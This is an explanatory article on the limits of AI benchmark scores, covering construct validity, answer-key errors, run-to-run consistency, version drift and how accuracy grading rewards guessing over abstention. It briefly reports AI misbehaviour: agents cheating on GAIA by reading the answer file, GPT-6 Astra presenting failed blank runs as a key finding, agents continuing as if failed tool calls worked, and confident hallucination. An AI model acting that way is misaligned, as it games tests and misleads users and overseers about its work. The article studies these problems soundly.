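# Why benchmark scores alone do not show whether an AI system can be trusted in use

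## What does a benchmark score tell you, and what does it leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the results, that researchers use to measure the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the system got right. Researchers call it the benchmark score, the accuracy or the pass rate. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in huge amounts of it.

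Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent organisations rank models on public leaderboards. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that these rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Whether people can trust a system with a particular job also depends on what it does with questions it cannot answer, whether it behaves consistently, how it responds to a user who is wrong, and what else it does while producing a result.

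### How a benchmark works

A benchmark's builders start with something they want to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, call this the phenomenon. The builders then need tasks that stand in for it, an answer key, and a grader that compares each reply with the key. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers. The grader records a 1 if the answer exactly matches the key and a 0 if it does not. The score is the average of these values.

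Exact matching is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it suits only tasks with one short right answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of the grading. For essays, summaries and other open-ended work, builders use human raters (13.0%) or a model judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output (17.1%).

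Benchmark scores are good for comparing models because every model gets the same tasks and is graded against the same answer key. Most benchmarks are public, as Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, so outsiders can repeat the measurement. Scores also track progress over time, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts only one to three years. It then saturates, which means the best models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. Zhu cites a 2026 count by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks had already saturated. To get around this, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this works because scores on different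 benchmarks rise and fall together, even across nominally different subjects.

### What the average throws away

Suppose two systems take the same 100-question test. System A answers every question, gets 80 right, and gives its 20 wrong answers in the same confident tone as the right ones. System B also gets 80 right, but replies "I don't know" to the other 20.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
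| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Confident wrong answers | 20 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20 |
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the answers given that are right | 80% | 100% |

A reply can be right, wrong or withheld, but the grader records only whether it is right. For anyone who has to act on the replies, the difference between wrong and withheld can matter more than the score. Suppose a person can check or answer a question for $5, and an unnoticed error costs $500. Without any checking, System A makes 20 unnoticed errors in 100 replies, which cost $10,000. System B passes 20 questions to a person, which costs $100. The owner of System A could pay a person to check its work, but its replies don't show which ones are wrong, so the person would have to check all 100, for $500.

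The prices are invented and System B is an ideal case, since a real system will also withhold some answers that it would have got right. There are also uses, such as suggesting titles for a talk, where a bad answer costs nothing and the two systems are worth about the same. A score of 80% is compatible with either situation. (Grading that treats A and B alike also gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess.)

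System B tends to abstain, which means it doesn't give a definite answer but says "I don't know", asks for missing details or points out a false premise. The 80% score doesn't show this, and it leaves out several other properties too. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. A system that answers 80 questions correctly on Monday may answer a different set of 80 on Tuesday, with no change in its score.

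Robustness means performing as well when wording, data format or tools change in ways that should not matter. Kearns cites several studies in which a paraphrase, or a change of names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It has little chance to appear in a test where no user pushes back. Safe behaviour matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database. An agent can reach the correct final state, and so pass the test, even if it deleted files nobody asked it to touch along the way.

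These properties are largely tendencies, whereas people usually read a benchmark score as a measure of capability. A capability is something a system can do, given suitable instructions and a fair number of attempts. A tendency is what it usually does in a certain kind of situation when it could act in more than one way. System A can presumably say "I don't know" when asked to, but it does not usually say so when it is about to give a wrong answer.

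Showing that a system can do something takes different evidence from showing that it tends to do it. One correct proof is strong evidence that a system can prove a theorem, provided that the proof was not in its training data. But a single honest "I don't know" is weak evidence that the system usually admits ignorance, because it may make up answers to the next twenty questions. To measure a tendency, a tester needs to record how often the behavior occurs across many situations that resemble actual use, including some that make the wrong behavior more likely, such as a question with no answer.

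Ordinary benchmark practice can leave a model no permitted way to say that it is unsure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Where the grader needed an exact match, they added instructions such as "Respond only with a number", a sensible choice for scoring, so that a program could score as many replies as possible.

One remedy is to report more numbers. In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), which reported accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency side by side. They applied all seven metrics, where possible, to each of 16 core scenarios. Readers could then see when a model led on accuracy but trailed on calibration, which a single ranking would have hidden. HELM predates the wide use of agents, and none of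 its original metrics covers sycophancy or conduct with tools. As with any benchmark, its usefulness also depends on whether each metric measures what it is named for.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot observe a personality trait directly and a questionnaire may fail to measure it. They say that a questionnaire that does measure the trait has construct validity. For AI, Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Kearns says that users want a system that can do mathematics so that it can file taxes or price insurance, and that they do not care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

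A model can score well on a benchmark for mundane reasons without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Scores can also be misleading because of contamination, where the test questions turn up in the training data and the model reproduces answers from memory. Epoch AI also describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

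Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark builders guard against such failures. They searched 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and two rounds of screening left 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts coded each one for its phenomenon, tasks, metric and claims. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, typically for concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Builders took all their items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their items in another 27.0%.

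Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these estimates or tests, readers can mistake a chance difference between scores for a real one. If the 100 questions in the earlier example are a random sample of the questions that matter, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so another system's four-point lead may be luck. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about two and a half points.

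The review also has limits. When a second expert coded a sample of 46 articles, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An article that presents no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. The review also includes no articles from after 2024. There is less information from after that date, and it is no more reassuring. Epoch AI began to audit individual benchmarks in October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a batch of eight, one was rated Verified, three were rated Flawed, and four had too little information to judge.

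Desai and colleagues used benchmark scores to test whether the benchmarks were valid. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of something else. But tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, so a good result on one is a poor guide to the result on another. The tests may still be good, since two teams can mean different and equally defensible things by "bias".

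Their strongest example is BBQ, a bias test with questions about people from different social groups. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, so BBQ accuracy may largely measure reasoning. It is also often the only bias figure that companies report with a new commercial model. Buyers who treat it as evidence of a model's tendency toward bias may be looking at another measure of capability.

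### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark can measure the right thing with good tasks and still mislead because some of its recorded answers are wrong. If 5 questions in 100 have a faulty answer key or ambiguous wording, a system that never errs will score about 95%. A system that makes several real mistakes may get the same score if it happens to match the faulty key on other questions. Once scores reach the mid-nineties, developers tend to attribute the remaining failures to noise, declare the benchmark solved and move on to a harder one without checking which of those failures were real.

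In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues inspected questions that leading models had got wrong on fifteen popular benchmarks, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. A perfect score is attainable on the cleaned sets, which they called "platinum benchmarks", so any remaining errors are the model's. The best models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems. Those models are long out of date, and the finding doesn't show how often a 2026 model fails such problems. But wrong labels still limit what a benchmark can measure. The difference between an error rate of 1% and 0.01% matters a good deal to a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month, and a benchmark with 5% of its labels wrong cannot distinguish the two.

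### Top of the index, short of the standard at work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI compared its own index with work that its staff do. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output against the rubric it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it.

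An answer key tends to miss failures like the one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Clearly defined work is also the easiest to grade automatically, and benchmarks contain a lot of it.

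The November round covered newer models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

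A combined index also hides differences between the top models, which can tie because their strengths offset each other. For example, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. The evidence from the work tasks is also limited, because it comes from a small number of tasks at one research organisation, graded to that organisation's taste. In October, the two leading models scored close together on both the index and the rubric, and the index was a reasonable guide to which models deserved a trial. It could not show that a person would still have to check and fix the models' work, which Epoch learned only from the trial.

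## Will the system do the same thing again?

Even a careful trial shows only what a system did on one occasion. A language model can reply differently to the same request, and an agent that takes dozens of steps can vary at each one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. The airline could face complaints and legal trouble for treating identical claims differently.

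### Counting successes over repeated runs

To find out how often this happens, a tester has to run each task several times. Let p be the system's long-run success rate on one task. The usual benchmark score estimates the average of p over all the tasks, which researchers also call pass@1. Two other measures have names that are easy to confuse:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
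- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts it equals p^k, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out.

More attempts push pass@k up and pass^k down. Testers average both over the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly between success and failure. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

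Suppose two agents both score 80% on a set of 100 tasks. The fixed agent always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20. The variable agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Fixed agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The owner of the fixed agent can learn which 20 tasks it fails and give them to someone else, which isn't possible with the variable agent because any task may fail on any day. But if results are easy to check, the variable agent is the better choice, since five attempts at a task will almost always include a success.

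Outcome consistency doesn't depend on whether an agent succeeds, so an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, one agent solved 79.1% of its tasks and another solved 16.7%, yet their outcome consistency was 0.81 and 0.80 respectively.

Scores from only a few runs also come out somewhat too high. With five runs, a task can only score 1 (all the same), 0.36 (a four-to-one split) or 0.04 (three to two). An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly. Older figures are too low, because the formula in the study's preprint gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

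### Repeated runs on recent benchmarks

Real agents fall between the fixed agent and the variable one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final state of the records, so an attempt failed if the agent changed the wrong record or made an extra change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If its success rate had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them. So it must do many of the tasks dependably and others only some of the time. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B was closer to the variable agent. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% every time.

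Rankings can change with the measure. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in that test on single attempts and second when all 20 attempts had to succeed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, compared Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 over five runs. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full credit all five times on 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus 5.5. A developer who can run several attempts and test the results would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

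A steady benchmark score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, yet its overall score was the most stable because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect in a test where the average score hardly changed over five runs, although only 12 of the 24 tasks with at least one pass had a pass every time. Most tasks in that test gave nearly identical results on each run, but a minority varied widely, and a tester has to check results task by task to find that minority.

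### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure more than repeated success. They surveyed how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
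| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools break down |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
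| | Prompt | Share kept after a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successes from failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

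The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times. To test robustness, they also wrote five rewordings of each task with another model's help, injected faults into tool calls, and changed data formats.

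Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Among the dimensions of reliability, calibration improved and rule violations became rarer in recent models, but consistency improved little.

On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and nine of the 15 agents score between 0.67 and 0.73. An agent would score 0.68 if half of its tasks turned out the same way all five times and the other half split four to one. Results can also differ between benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined score for the consistency of outcomes, actions and resources, which is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

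The agents were better at repeating the mix of actions than their order. The 15 agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on repeating the mix and between 0.58 and 0.78 on repeating the order. For example, a coding agent might write its tests before changing a program on one run and afterwards on the next. The finished program may be equally good, but a changing order makes the work harder to audit or undo.

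Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can differ in more ways. Another likely reason is that small models consistently fail more tasks, and the formula counts repeated failure as consistency. Some agents became more consistent on harder GAIA questions, which the researchers attribute to repeated failure. So a high consistency score is not enough by itself to recommend a small model, and it also matters which tasks the model repeatedly gets right.

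### Why runs differ at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same reply. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever they could, but their runs still differed.

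Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the resulting changes look random to them. These changes are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token it picked.

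An AI company sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further from there. When the company's engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

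Rabanser and colleagues also list the unpredictable timing of parallel work inside a chip as a cause of differing results. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, because the usual operations give the same result every time if the batch is the same.

Rounding probably explains only part of the variation in the Princeton results. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature. The researchers therefore ran them at the providers' default settings, so random choice may have played a part. Test conditions can also change between runs, because GAIA agents browse the live web and the customer in τ-bench is another language model, whose replies can vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that an ambiguous instruction can lead an agent to do different things on different runs. In that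 study, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

Small differences also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. If one changed word in a search query brings up a different web page, the agent works from different information for the rest of the task.

Removing all the randomness would make an agent repeat its mistakes as exactly as its successes. It would also make the agent consistent only for identical requests. The agent may still treat a customer who types "Friday AM" differently from one who types "Friday morning."

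### Rewording, format changes and tool faults

To reword the prompts, Rabanser and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. One question about the population of a capital city became a lower-case note that ended "latest census pls". The tracker's scores for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96, meaning that accuracy fell by about a quarter for the most sensitive agent and very little for the least sensitive.

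Most of the leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers think the structure of the tasks explains the difference. An airline agent has a short list of tools, and a clumsy request to change a flight still leads to the same few actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can start a different search, and the error grows with each step. Some of the loss may also come from the rewordings themselves. GPT-4o had instructions to keep every detail when it reworded the tasks, but if it blurred one, an agent could fail for reasons unrelated to sensitivity to style.

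Changes of format caused much less trouble. When the researchers renamed data fields, for example, and switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. Twelve of the 15 agents also kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed with timeouts, server errors and refused connections. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the agents handle technical breakdowns better than a change of phrasing.

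The fault test was fairly gentle, though. The study injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in its published pseudocode the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the probabilities given there, about one faulty call in ten still fails, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts at their business tasks by the main thing that went wrong, and trouble with tools was by far the most common. In 79.9% of failures on average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a lookup that found nothing, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. For GPT-6 Astra the share was 97%. These are shares of failures, so they do not mean Astra failed more often than weaker models. The two studies are compatible because they cover different kinds of trouble.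 Trying again can get past a timeout, but it does not help with a search under the wrong name or a change that company policy forbids. A buyer who reads that an agent is robust to tool faults should ask which faults the testers used.

### What the Princeton results leave open

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work agents do. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another could produce a different profile. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. There are only 26 airline tasks, so a single task can change a score by almost four percentage points. Testing at temperature zero may also make some agents look more consistent than they are in use, since developers often choose a higher setting to get the best accuracy.

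The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a file the agents could open, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before the final results, so accuracy figures from the earlier version are less reliable.

As of late November 2026, Princeton's tracker had no models newer than the 15 in the paper. It still lacked Claude Opus 4.8 and the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The repeated runs in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and by Li and colleagues include more recent models and show that results are still uneven, but not whether those models have become less sensitive to rewording.

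### Changes from one version to the next

Developers replace their models every few months. An organisation that has thoroughly tested one version may assume the results carry over to the next, especially if the name is nearly the same.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive versions of models from each of four open families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave every version the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three different prompts. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8 points from one version to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where only chance moved them. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

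The models in this audit were small, with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions. A fall as steep as Qwen's may partly reflect how the new model version handled the test's answer format, and the audit cannot separate this from other causes. Still, a model's old score was a poor guide to the score its new version would get on the same test, which undermines the practice of carrying scores forward, at least for models like these.

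The audit did not include closed commercial models, but Fan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found large shifts between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The business tasks from Li and colleagues offer a more recent example. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts, GPT-5.6-sol on 61.9% and GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three, on 58.3%. A company that moved from GPT-5.4 to Astra for this kind of work would have had more failed first attempts, although Astra ranked higher when all 20 attempts had to succeed.

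A system can also change while the model stays the same, such as when someone edits its instructions or connects a new tool. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results support claims only about the exact configuration tested. After any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, they recommend that the owner record the change and retest whatever it affects.

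### When variation is harmless or useful

Someone who asks a model for ideas usually wants different ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can leave out metrics that conflict with the purpose of the work. For creative tasks, they suggest dropping the metrics for the mix and order of actions. A higher temperature helps in these tasks because it produces more variety. Different phrasing also does no harm when the content is right. If a model wrote 80 differently worded biographies of Feynman and all were accurate, any one of them would serve the reader.

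Variation is also useful when results are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the right measure for that purpose. If the tests miss a failure, the programmer may keep a bad version. But an airline can't process a customer's refund five times and keep the best result. If its agent handles the same kind of claim hundreds of times a week and nobody reviews the decisions, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

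## Does grading by accuracy reward guessing?

Repeated runs show how often a system gets a task wrong, but not why it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it isn't sure. One possible reason is that the tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) makes this argument about hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models make with confidence. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and some of the evidence comes from its models.

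### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Accuracy benchmarks don't deduct points for wrong answers, so a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will look better than one that admits uncertainty.

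Kalai and colleagues prove that under accuracy grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This is because one of the possible answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, because a blind pick from four options earns a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, a model needs some relevant information for its guess to have a realistic chance of being right.

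Better models will guess less often, but there are some answers no model could find, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

### Facts that appear only once

Models have to guess partly because pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches them to predict the next word from patterns in text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so models learn them well. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once in that text, perhaps in an obituary.

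Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen at all. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, that suggests many others are missing. The model still completes "She was born on" with a date, because such sentences usually continue that way.

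This would happen even if the training text contained no errors. But the bound applies only to pretraining, and it doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these usually get several mentions online. The researchers suggest this may be due to how models represent such information. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but the researchers worry that accuracy scores give developers a reason not to teach it.

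### How a penalty changes the best choice

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). For example, if a model is 60% sure and the penalty is 3, answering is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points. The model should abstain, since it would need to be more than 75% sure for an answer to pay off.

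| Penalty for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams, and statisticians worked out the threshold rule decades ago. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. The test can also give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, the confidence threshold for answering is again 75%.

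### What ten influential benchmarks reward

To see how common the problem is, the researchers looked at four leaderboards in mid-2025: HELM's Capabilities leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench (a test of fixing software bugs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields). Of the ten benchmarks these leaderboards used, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

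In WildBench, a model judge scores replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Even on this scale, "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors can earn 5 or 6.

The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has since stopped updating. Other tests do reward abstention, such as the bias test BBQ, where the right answer to many questions is that there isn't enough information to tell. But the survey covered benchmarks that developers often quote in their announcements, and these scores are the most likely to influence which models they build and release.

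### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions with no further instructions, then told the models never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
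| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no instructions, o4-mini has the higher benchmark score, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also scores slightly higher when both models have to guess, so its lower score without instructions was due to abstaining rather than to having learned fewer facts. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers it gave when it had to guess were right, which suggests that most of its abstentions were sensible.

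The comparison also shows that accuracy scores don't fully determine what developers do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on this test than its predecessor.

### The open-rubric experiment

The researchers then tested whether accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains. The researchers tried this self-consistency check on all the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5's average scores were:

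| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty (ordinary accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The scores in the first two rows imply that the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. But it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of 7 points. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, by 3 to 13 points.

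With the rule stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, abstaining is pointless because errors don't lower the score, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points at that penalty therefore came from a second attempt and not from abstention.

The hidden penalty was also enough to make the check look worthwhile, as the second row shows. Stating the rule helps in a different way, by letting a cautious model show what it can answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions told it to guess.

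Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

In all but one case, the models in this experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Other researchers have found that models barely respond to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The questions covered mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

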